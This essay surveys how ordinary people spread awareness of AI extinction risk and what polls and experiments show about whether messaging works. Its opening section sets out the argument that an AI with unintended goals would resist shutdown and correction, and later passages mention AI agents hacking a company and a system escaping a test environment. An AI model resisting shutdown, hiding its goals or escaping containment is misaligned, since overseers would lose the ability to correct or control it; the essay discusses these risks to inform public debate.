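# How ordinary people can spread understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and what is known about whether it works

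## What people are trying to spread, and how its effect is measured

Existential risk from AI is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. For years the idea circulated mainly among a small number of researchers and writers. Now people who do not work on AI also try to spread the idea by talking to friends and colleagues, making videos and podcasts, writing fiction, teaching, and running forums and local groups. They disagree about what to say and to whom, and some critics think that popular campaigns about extinction do harm. Evidence on whether these efforts work is hard to interpret because an audience can change in several ways, and a change that follows a message may have other causes.

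### The core claim

AI systems are becoming more capable, and several companies openly aim to build superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Developers train such a system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing out its goals, and then they test its behaviour. A system that passes may have the goals its developers wanted, or other goals that produce the same behaviour in tests, and there is currently no reliable way to tell which.

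The next step in the argument is that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gain resources and to avoid shutdown, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. Engineers can fix a weak system with the wrong goals, but one that outperforms people at planning, persuasion and computer hacking might prevent them from fixing it, and people would then lose control permanently. The argument does not assume that the system is conscious or hates anyone.

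Experts dispute most of these steps, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Of the respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, 35% that people can always turn a misbehaving AI off, and 42% that AI able to outdo the best human scientists is too far away to worry about. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so a fair number of the doubters still think the risks deserve researchers' attention. The least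 concerned respondents also knew the least about AI safety research. Unfamiliarity may make people complacent, or people who find the argument weak may stop reading about it. The percentages are rough, partly because only about one in ten of those invited replied.

### Awareness, understanding, concern, salience and mobilisation

Ruth, a hypothetical retired nurse, has heard that AI might one day escape human control, and she can name this as a risk people talk about. This is awareness, and it does not require her to believe the claim. If a pollster asks how worried she is, she answers "somewhat". Her answer measures concern, which is how likely or serious a person says the risk is. She lacks understanding, because she could not explain why a computer program would resist the people running it, or what a sceptic would reply. Salience is how important an issue is to a person compared with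 other issues. AI has low salience for Ruth, who thinks about hospital waiting times and her rent when she votes. She has never written to her representative about AI, and getting her to do so, now that she is already somewhat concerned, would be mobilisation.

Understanding and concern can change separately, and even in opposite directions. Suppose a friend spends an evening taking Ruth through the argument and the best objections to it. She understands the issue better afterward, but she may well be less concerned, because one of the objections convinces her. That result would please somebody who wants an informed public, but not somebody campaigning for a halt to superintelligence. A frightening headline could make her more concerned without improving her understanding. Most polls measure concern, which takes a single question. Far fewer researchers measure understanding, which takes a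 quiz or an open-ended interview.

### How the message reached a mass audience

Much of the early discussion of AI risk took place on LessWrong, an online forum that the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) brought the arguments to readers of serious non-fiction. Newspapers started to cover them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and in March 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

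On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed. The statement was deliberately brief, and gave no argument, probability or account of how extinction would happen. The Center's *Statement on AI Risk* explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the organisation wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern. The statement therefore mainly served awareness, since readers could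 learn from it that serious people were worried but not why.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in September 2025, gives the argument at book length and goes further than the 2023 statement, whose signatories agreed only that the risk deserves priority. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, human extinction is the expected result, and they call for an international halt. Many people accept the statement but reject the book, so "spreading the message" can refer to at least two messages, one much stronger than the other.

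By the autumn of 2026 the risks of advanced AI were ordinary news. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press report on a national poll, described the possibility of AI evading human control as once science fiction and now a pressing concern. It noted that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown, while President Trump resisted one for fear of giving China an advantage. Someone who wants to send a friend an introduction no longer has to start with a forum post. *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026), a guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, suggests an episode of *The Ezra Klein Show*, a video from the animated science channel Kurzgesagt, and a podcast about a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

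### Public opinion in late 2026

Wiblin's guide is based on the premise that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast. It links to the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported. The center interviewed 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Sixty-four per cent said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% said it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

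The poll supports the American part of Wiblin's premise but has no bearing on Europe or Australia. "Too fast" also doesn't mean the same as "dangerously fast". A Minnesota truck driver interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders said his main worry about AI was job losses, including his own. YouGov polled 1,287 UK adults and found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity (29% were very concerned and 45% somewhat concerned; the figures don't sum to 75% because of rounding).

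Other American polls from September 2026 asked about catastrophe directly. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of adults were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents in another poll saw at least a moderate risk of that outcome. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but would rather slow AI development than stop it.

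These figures do not show that seven in ten Americans accept the core claim. A person who fears a terrorist using a chatbot and a person who fears a superintelligence with its own goals can give the same answer to the question about survival. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The wording also matters, because it takes much less to be concerned that something could happen than to think it likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026 in which 27% called extinction from AI likely and 6% named AI among their top two issues.

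Concern that AI will end the human race fell after 2023 and then rose again. In spring 2023, YouGov found that 46% of US adult citizens were very or somewhat concerned about this. By late 2024 the figure for US adults was 36%, according to YouGov data reported by MarketingProfs, and YouGov recorded an increase during 2025. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

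### How researchers measure persuasion

The simplest way to find out whether a video changes minds is a pre/post study, in which people answer the same question before and after watching it. Its weakness is that any change caused by something else in between is also counted as the video's effect.

Suppose the organisers of a screening question 200 people. Beforehand 80 of them, or 40%, say they are concerned about extinction from AI. A week after the video 100 of them do, or 50%, and the organisers announce a gain of 10 percentage points. But in that same week an AI system broke out of a test environment and the story was on every front page. Now suppose the organisers had recruited 400 people, tossed a coin for each, and shown the other half a video about gardening. In the gardening group, too, concern goes from 40% to 50%. The effect of the AI video is the change in its own audience minus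 the change in the comparison group:

(50 − 40) − (50 − 40) = 0 percentage points.

The second version is a randomised experiment. Because chance decides who sees which video, the two groups start out alike on average and live through the same news, so a later difference between them shows the effect of the video. The imaginary 10 points are realistic, since the figure from YouGov's extinction question fell by that much between 2023 and late 2024. A pre/post study run during such a decline could have missed the effect of a message that worked.

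Even with random assignment, two groups of 200 people who saw the same thing can easily differ by up to 10 points by chance when opinion is split about evenly. An experimenter needs roughly 1,600 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points. Field combined the two designs, asking experts to rate nine statements before and after reading a randomly assigned text. Three of the texts warned of dangers from technology. The fourth, used for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction or human-level AI. This was a better comparison than a text about gardening because it separates the effect of the warnings from the effect of merely thinking about AI. But the 111 respondents were split among four texts, so each group had fewer than 30 people, enough to detect only a very large effect.

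Researchers give results in percentage points when a question has a yes or no answer. When people answer on a scale, say from 0 to 10, researchers often give results in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 2.5 points, a message that raises the average by half a point has an effect of 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.2 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve and half the audience counts as concerned before the message, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations raises that share to about 58%.

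An effect measured a minute after the video may be gone within days. Persistence is the share of a change in view that remains after days, weeks or months. If a 10-point difference between the groups has shrunk to 4 points a month later, 40% of it has persisted. To measure persistence, researchers have to question the same people again, and some of them will not answer. If the viewers who disliked the video drop out, the remaining effect will look bigger than it is.

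Finally, respondents tend to give the answer they think the questioner wants, which survey researchers call a demand effect. A comparison group does not solve this, because only the people who watched the film about AI catastrophe can guess what the next question is for. To reduce this effect, experimenters try to hide the purpose of the study, ask the questions later in a seemingly unrelated survey, or record an action, such as signing a petition.

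Polls have a milder form of the same problem. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, repeated a YouGov question about pausing some AI research, but changed the wording. It said that "some" technology leaders backed the pause, where one YouGov version had said more than a thousand, and added that other leaders disagreed. Support was 51%, compared with 58–61% in YouGov's versions, though different samples may account for part of the gap. YouGov ran a similar check on its own question about extinction. It removed wording that took the danger for granted and earlier questions that might have primed people, and got almost identical results.

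People may also overstate or understate their worry, because both panic and complacency are embarrassing. To check for this, Rethink Priorities asked respondents what share of the public they thought would call extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18%, while 9% called it that likely themselves. Some respondents may have hidden a fear they were embarrassed by, or they may have been bad at guessing what other people think, and the poll results don't show which.

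## The case for telling everyone plainly that AI could cause extinction

Many people worry about AI, but few rank it near the top of their political concerns. Wiblin thinks this gap is the main obstacle to government action, and that ordinary people can help close it by saying candidly what they fear. Three organizations also call on people to speak up: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, in *Take Action*; PauseAI, a volunteer movement for a global pause in AI development, in *Take action*; and ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, in *Superintelligent AI*.

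### Why silence would matter

The argument assumes that governments could stop the race to superintelligence if they wanted to. Wiblin thinks the United States could do so easily, because only a few thousand people have the expertise and the work requires tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in huge buildings at known locations. If China also came to see the race as unacceptably dangerous, he expects a treaty would be much easier to reach. If it didn't, he suggests technical briefings, concessions on other policies, threats and, as a last resort, sabotage. This is the most speculative part of his case, and someone can warn friends about extinction without accepting it.

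The next premise is that politicians follow the public. Team Human's petition *#TeamHuman*, led by popular video creators, is based on the same idea, that governments won't act until they see how much people care. Wiblin adds that politicians particularly fear blame for a disaster they had been warned about. That gives campaigners a reason to name extinction, because a minister who heard only that AI "raises challenges" could later say nobody had mentioned losing control of it.

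On this view, most people are already uneasy about AI but don't treat it as a priority. Wiblin thinks a country would have to rank AI risk first, or perhaps second or third, among its priorities before its government went as far as he wants. In the poll Jain reported, only 6% of American voters named AI among their top two issues. Wiblin expects further AI incidents to cause sudden jumps in both how worried people are and how high a priority they give the issue. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) argues that there is probably little time left to slow AI down and that extra money would help within weeks rather than months. Gates used to run a grassroots group, and so knows the field but also has a stake in it.

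Wiblin suggests starting with friends and colleagues because people learn from those they trust which views are reasonable. Ruth, the retired nurse, is somewhat worried about AI, but she has never heard anyone she respects bring it up. She may conclude that sensible people don't worry about it and so keep quiet too, which gives her neighbours the same impression.

A simple model from sociology shows how much one person could matter here. Suppose ten colleagues are all privately worried, but each will say so only after a certain number of others have. The first will speak without waiting for anyone, the second needs one person to have spoken, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first speaks, which is enough for the second, and soon all ten have spoken. Now suppose the second colleague is slightly shyer and needs two people. The first speaks, nobody follows,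 and she looks like a crank among nine people who don't care. But if either the second or the third speaks up anyway, the other eight follow.

In a preference cascade, each person who takes a position publicly makes it easier for the next person to do so. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) describes a year of trying to start one among Canadian politicians on ControlAI's behalf. Since July 2025, Ishual has personally briefed more than 135 of Canada's roughly 430 members of parliament and senators, and more than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support ControlAI's statement. Publishing their names shows other politicians that they would not be alone in signing. ControlAI considers it essential to preventing the threat that people know about it and know that others know too. The Canadian numbers are hard to interpret, though, because politicians who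 agree to a half-hour briefing may already have been sympathetic.

A cascade also requires people to be more worried than they let on. The little evidence from the early years suggests the opposite. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, respondents guessed that about twice as many people considered extinction from AI likely as actually did, although opinion has changed a great deal since. Wiblin believes a cascade is already under way and that attitudes have shifted as more people have spoken. But over the same period AI agents hacked a real company and the leaders of AI firms called for a slowdown, so it's hard to say how much of the shift came from conversation, and a study comparing attitudes before and after wouldn't separate these causes either.

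Most of these premises are empirical. Surveys can show whether worried people come to rank AI higher, experiments can test whether hearing from a friend changes anyone's mind, and past campaigns give some idea of whether politicians listen. Whether stopping superintelligence would be good is a different kind of question. Someone who thinks the technology will cure cancer and won't kill anyone has no reason to want the campaign to succeed.

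### What the campaigners ask people to do

Wiblin wrote his guide for people who can't switch to working on AI full time, and he suggests they pick one of its seven projects and start within the week. The first three are ways of speaking up.

The first is to tell friends, family and colleagues candidly about one's concerns, a step he says many people miss. He recommends noticing who is starting to worry and sending them something informative. He also recommends describing how one's own thinking has changed and how the situation feels, and suggesting specific things worried people can do. People can also explain their views, with reasons, in a group chat where others find them credible. He thinks this is worth doing outside the United States and China as well. If a middle-sized country declared a national emergency over AI companies using AI to build better AI, other governments might find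 it easier to treat the matter as a priority.

Wiblin's second project is to post about AI on social media, repeatedly, including in replies to other people. He says someone is paying for bot farms, large networks of automated accounts, to make it look as if most people oppose regulation and want to push harder in the AI race. He sees the bots daily but doesn't know who is behind them. He infers that they work, since someone bothers to pay for them and journalists and officials spend so much time on Twitter. He wants real people to respond by posting what they think. There are too few AI professionals to do this alone, and the aim is to show what ordinary people believe.

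The third project, which takes more effort, is to write to elected representatives, phone them and visit them in person. Wiblin says representatives take personal contact very seriously when a constituent has obviously gone to some trouble to make it, a claim political scientists have tested.

MIRI and PauseAI cover many of the same topics, but with a different approach. On its page, which dates from around October 2024, MIRI mainly asks readers to start conversations and improve their own and other people's understanding. It advises them to prefer communication that scales, since a podcast with hundreds of listeners may be a better use of time than a private talk. It also advises them to try to build a large coalition instead of a small passionate one, avoid making AI a partisan issue, and distrust the reasoning that something must be done, this is something, and therefore this must be done.

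PauseAI wants people to act sooner and polish less. As of April 2026 its list included joining a local group, protesting, lobbying, handing out flyers, making memes and signing petitions, and it described emails to politicians as "completely overpowered". Volunteers should get projects out quickly and improve them as they go, instead of spending months revising a document. Another version, PauseAI's *Get Involved*, sorts the tasks by the time a person has:

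- Five minutes is enough to sign a petition.
- An hour is enough to write to a representative, or to talk to a neighbour with a guide to common counterarguments at hand.
- Someone with a few hours can phone legislators' offices.
- Someone with a day can attend a protest or organise one.
- People who want to go "all in" can found a local chapter or apply for a stipend.

The two organisations disagree a little about private conversation. MIRI ranks it below communication that can reach many people, while PauseAI tells local organisers that personal contact is generally the best way to get people to act. Both could be right, because MIRI is mostly discussing how to raise awareness and PauseAI how to mobilise people.

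PauseAI also tells its readers that few people are aware of AI risks yet. Wiblin, writing seven months later, assumes instead that large majorities are already worried, and polls support him, at least in the United States. The difference affects what a conversation should achieve. Ruth's friend has to inform her if she has never heard of the risk, but if she has heard of it and shrugged it off, it may help more for her to see that someone she trusts takes it seriously enough to mention over lunch.

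Earlier advice was much vaguer. *Fighting For Our Lives*, a LessWrong post from about February 2023, addressed readers as "the resistance" and urged them to "scream about the problem as loud and convincingly as we can". The main aim was to persuade AI researchers to switch from making AI more capable to making it safe. The post suggested getting Yudkowsky onto bigger platforms, recruiting charismatic people and studying how cults had spread their messages, and it ended by asking whether anyone wanted to get organised. One commenter replied that raising awareness was not a solution, and described the idea as something between an appeal to magic and a pyramid scheme. The writer answered that nobody had claimed awareness was enough on its own.

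MIRI later argued similarly that awareness can't save the world on its own but looks like an important precursor to a policy response. Campaigners in 2026 can usually name the response they want, and a worried person can now ask a representative to support a specific bill or an international treaty. ControlAI's *Ways to take action* recommends referring to relevant legislation or upcoming votes, and asks people who sign a petition to explain to their professional contacts why they signed.

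Some plans still rely mainly on noise. *Memo* (Grace, 2026) proposes a membership group called Firebell, whose members would sign up to one statement calling AI an emergency and a grave danger to humanity, then "make noise" and recruit more members. Grace's ideas include dinners, posts, bell earrings, ringing bells across a city at eight every evening, and possibly leaderboards of who has recruited the most people. Because members recruit members, the structure resembles the pyramid schemes the commenter complained about. If the cascade argument is right, though, the group has a purpose beyond growth, since a visible crowd would let hesitant people join in. If people aren't hiding their worry, the noise wouldn't have that effect.

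### The "Do not accept" campaign

In November 2026 MIRI launched a campaign called "Do not accept" with the agency Don't Panic. It consists of a website, outdoor advertising in New York, and a short film that MIRI intends to show in cinemas. The name refers to the terms and conditions that people accept without reading. MIRI's chief executive said the public never agreed to the risks of superintelligence, and that the campaign would let people see what companies were signing them up for and refuse.

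The LessWrong user rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, welcomed the campaign but doubted that it would convince newcomers. The film tells viewers that superintelligence threatens everything we love, and its emotional force comes from the prospect of human extinction. It then asks them to help stop superintelligence without explaining how superintelligence would lead to extinction. An emotional appeal normally shows people something bad, makes them feel bad about it, and tells them what they can do to stop it. In this film the feeling is about extinction but the request is about superintelligence, so it can at most persuade people that extinction is bad, which they already believed. The campaign doesn't define superintelligence either, even on its website. rcc compared the film to an advertisement claiming that scientists are trying to kill you, with a web address for anyone who wants to know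 why.

Caleb Biddulph, replying in the same thread, thought the reference to *The Terminator* was fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know from the film that an AI might turn on humanity. He wrote that there are many introductions for readers who enjoy intellectual arguments, but many other people respond better when the feeling comes first and the explanation later. rcc didn't object to leading with emotion but thought the film reference wouldn't help, because most people's idea of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots and jokes about its mistakes. Seth Herd supported the campaign for a different reason. He argued that societies advertise what they care about, so an absence of advertisements suggests that hardly anyone cares. He thought even a bare reminder would mean something to people who already half know about the problem.

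Herd's defence is the stronger one because it doesn't require the film to persuade anybody. A reminder can make people who are already concerned, as most Americans now are, think about the issue more. But rcc's objection still applies to what those viewers conclude. More of Quinnipiac's respondents worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting by itself, so many viewers may fill in the missing step by imagining a terrorist or a hostile government using AI. They would leave the cinema more worried, and perhaps more eager for their own country to build superintelligence first. Adding a sentence saying that nobody knows how to control such a system would make that interpretation less likely. ControlAI includes a sentence like this in its own short statement of the danger, directly before the claim that building superintelligence anywhere could cause human extinction.

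### The argument from candour

There is also a case for the plain message even if it isn't the most persuasive one. Suppose Ruth's friend fears extinction but talks to her only about deepfakes, because they are easier to bring up. Ruth will misunderstand what her friend believes. She may also support the wrong remedy, such as a law requiring labels on fake videos, which would address everything she had heard about but do nothing about superintelligence. MIRI makes the related point that policymakers will need to understand the problem itself, not just support one policy that looks sensible today, because some developments will be surprising.

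Softening a message can also weaken it, because people judge a danger partly by how alarmed the speaker seems. PauseAI therefore advises against hedging by default. Caveats can go in a footnote or wait until someone asks, and speakers who are worried shouldn't hide it.

Listeners may also notice when somebody is holding back. According to a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, MIRI thinks the public is sick of messages tuned by focus groups and might rise up against AI if someone made the case clearly. This is uncertain, and tests in which messages about extinction rank low count against it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report, in an anniversary post with the same title as the book, that the book was an instant bestseller, that its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, and that a congressman held it up in Congress. A very blunt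 message can evidently get a hearing on both the left and the right, but sales and endorsements don't show whether readers changed their minds or how a gentler book would have done.

Candour also limits what campaigners can say. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can candidly say that AI could kill everyone, but not that it will. PauseAI's rule guards against speakers who sound calmer than they are, but less against those who overstate their certainty. MIRI asks for more, telling its readers to put truth-seeking ahead of winning every local argument and warning that manipulation is likely to backfire.

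Claims also tend to get stronger as they spread. Food & Water Watch's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a petition from a group that usually campaigns on food, water and climate, tells supporters that "top AI scientists" put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 10%. The letter it asks them to send to Congress attributes that figure to one person, a research lead at Anthropic. Other scientists have given similar estimates, so the plural isn't false, but a sceptical congressional aide who read both might wonder what else had been exaggerated. Grace hopes to prevent this drift by having all Firebell members endorse the same simple statement, though some of them will then be repeating words that don't quite match what they believe.

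People can be candid about extinction without opening with it. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* advises people to start with whatever already matters to the listener and build from there, for example by comparing AI with climate change. If Ruth's friend starts with the software at the hospital where Ruth used to work and gets to extinction in the same conversation, the friend has hidden nothing. But a campaign that talks about deepfakes for a year, and plans to bring up extinction once people trust it, is hiding its main concern for that year.

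## The case for starting from harms people already feel

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners who fear human extinction from AI should start with jobs and children, because people already worry about both. Researchers at the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, made this case in November 2025 with co-authors from the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They accept that AI could cause human extinction and want laws to make that less likely. Like Wiblin, they think politicians will act only once the public gives AI a higher priority, but they differ from him on framing, the choice of which aspect of a subject to put first. They would use public pressure over jobs and children to win laws that also reduce the chance of catastrophe.

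Trippenbach and colleagues begin by observing that no mass movement followed the 2023 extinction statement and three years of prominent warnings. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement came out but stayed extremely low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. But searches jump after most big news stories, and Trippenbach and colleagues concede that they don't reliably predict lasting mobilisation.

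Part of this picture is out of date. In late 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues found no strong evidence that concern about existential risk was growing, but in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll a large majority of American adults were concerned about human survival. The low priority people give to AI, which the strategy is meant to address, has changed less. Some of the figures also conflict. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder's 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Seismic's 2025 five-country survey as showing that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same survey as showing that concern held steady at around 60%. The two figures may come from different questions, and neither is reliable evidence of a trend.

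### Why extinction may be hard to take in

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons people don't respond well to warnings about extinction. The first comes from terror management theory, the idea that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, such as watching television. After a distracting task, everyone might rate how much they like a person who attacks their values. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" gets attention and then triggers the same defences, so most people dismiss it.

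The evidence for this is weak. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants tried to repeat a classic experiment on reminders of death, some with help from the original researchers, and could not reproduce the result under any conditions. Treger, Benau and Timko's *Not so terrifying after all* (2023) reported more failed replications. The most thorough review, Chen and colleagues' *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), covers between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. It concludes that some of the studies reflect a real effect, but that most had too few participants and many individual results may be spurious. It advises researchers to plan for a correlation of 0.18. In an experiment with two equal groups, that is a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations, which takes roughly 120 people per group to detect reliably. Replication Index's *R.I.P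 Terror Management* (2025) is harsher, and suggests that the same review may be the "nail in the coffin" for the theory.

The theory's claim that reminders of death make people think about death has held up better. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, confirmed it in a test of 3,447 people in 22 laboratories. But these thoughts came to mind more easily straight after the reminder than after a delay. Terror management researchers had often found defensive reactions only after a delay, which they explained by assuming that people first suppress thoughts of death and that the thoughts then rebound. The commentary *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption* argues that the new result contradicts this explanation.

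Even if the theory were right, it's unclear what it would predict about AI. People who already distrust large technology companies might hold on to that distrust when reminded of death, and so become more receptive to the warning. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms operates when people hear about AI.

Their second reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose some ability of AI systems doubles every four months. In three years it doubles nine times, so it grows by a factor of 2⁹ = 512. Someone who sees the first doubling, from 1 to 2, and expects the ability to keep rising by 1 every four months will predict a value of 10 instead of 512. Psychologists have demonstrated this error since the 1970s, and highly educated people who know about it still make it.

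The bias is well established, but it affects only part of the message. It can make a scenario like *AI 2027*, in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research, seem far-fetched. But the core claim that a system with the wrong goals might resist correction doesn't depend on how fast the system arrived. Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast, so the bias doesn't seem to have left them relaxed about the pace.

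The third reason is that nobody has experienced an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues rely here on the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. If Ruth, the retired nurse, has to decide whether the word "stubborn" describes her, she is more likely to remember it later than if she only has to decide whether it is printed in capitals. A 1997 meta-analysis supports the effect, but it concerns memory, and Ruth could remember a talk about extinction in detail without believing it.

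A related idea, the availability heuristic, fits the argument better. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. A parent can easily imagine a lonely teenager confiding in a chatbot, but most people have only films to draw on when they imagine an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the influence of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, to its audience's memories of real bombed cities. This version of the third reason can be tested, because if a lack of examples is the obstacle, a real example should make the distant danger more believable.

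### What the message test measured

To find out which subjects work best, Trippenbach and colleagues used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. When people rate messages one at a time, many give high marks to nearly all of them. MaxDiff instead shows a few messages together and makes each respondent choose the most and the least compelling. Suppose ten people see the same four messages and choose as follows:

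| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | (5 − 1) ÷ 10 = +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | (3 − 1) ÷ 10 = +0.2 |
| Mental health | 1 | 3 | (1 − 3) ÷ 10 = −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | (1 − 5) ÷ 10 = −0.4 |

The main test took place online on 20 and 21 October 2025, with 1,063 Americans. It used 18 messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, existential risk, inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions about which of four randomly chosen messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. The average respondent saw each message three or four times, and the whole sample saw each one about 3,500 times.

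Jobs came first and children second, and the three messages about children got the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that it was the lowest theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

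These rankings don't measure whether any message changed a belief or led anyone to act. The scores in the table always add up to zero, whether the four messages are all excellent or all useless. Suppose Ruth would write to her representative after reading any of the four, while her neighbour wouldn't write after reading any of them. If both pick jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least, their answers are identical, so a public made up of people like Ruth would produce the same scores as one made up of people like her neighbour. The test also relies on people to predict their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they went on to sign or write anything.

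Participants in Seismic's own focus groups cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain. So although jobs was the winning theme, a message about jobs could still produce few letters to Congress.

Three messages are also very few to represent a whole theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, in which the speaker's AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have averaged about zero. Better-written messages might have raised the score for extinction too, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than how a message presented it.

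Messaging strategist Anat Shenker-Osorio argued on the Cross Tabs podcast (*Say What You're For, with Anat Shenker-Osorio*, 2025) that most message testing, including MaxDiff and randomised trials, fails to reflect how people come across campaigns. People hear a slogan from a friend or see it repeatedly on a bus, rather than picking a favourite from a grid of four. A climate communicator who found the Seismic test useful still described it in *Messages, frames and messengers* as a single report arguing for one strategy.

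Extinction also came last in a randomised trial in Britain, but a different harm came first. According to its founder's forum post, the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI in March 2026 and measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The environment could not have come first in the American test because it wasn't among Seismic's six themes. More than a quarter of the British participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. This is better evidence than a prediction, but the total doesn't show which subject led them to sign.

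The founder sees the same pattern in the size of protests. More than 800 community groups in 49 US states oppose data centres, and a petition with over 1,800 signatures stopped one in a small Pennsylvania town, while PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. But PauseAI UK organised that march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with existing harms, and the two were represented in equal numbers. We can therefore learn little from the turnout about how many people would march over extinction alone, or how much adding present harms would help. People who oppose a data centre near their homes also have a specific decision to stop, and many care more about their electricity bills and the noise than about AI.

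### Leading up to extinction with a real incident

Some campaigners want to start with familiar harms and move on to the risk of catastrophe in the same conversation. The research firm Engagious used dial tests to try this approach in July and August 2026, in separate focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which sentences gain or lose their support.

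Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story in this order:

1. Present problems, such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems, for which the script used an incident at Hugging Face.
3. Future problems, including people using AI to cause catastrophic harm or gain control over others, and AI itself becoming a threat to humans.
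4. Specific government measures, such as official testing, compulsory reports of incidents and a way to switch an AI off in a crisis.

In the first round, in July, the script used warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who themselves run AI companies, as the reason to worry about the future problems. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. For the August round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had never heard of it and many were horrified. Engagious reports that future dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

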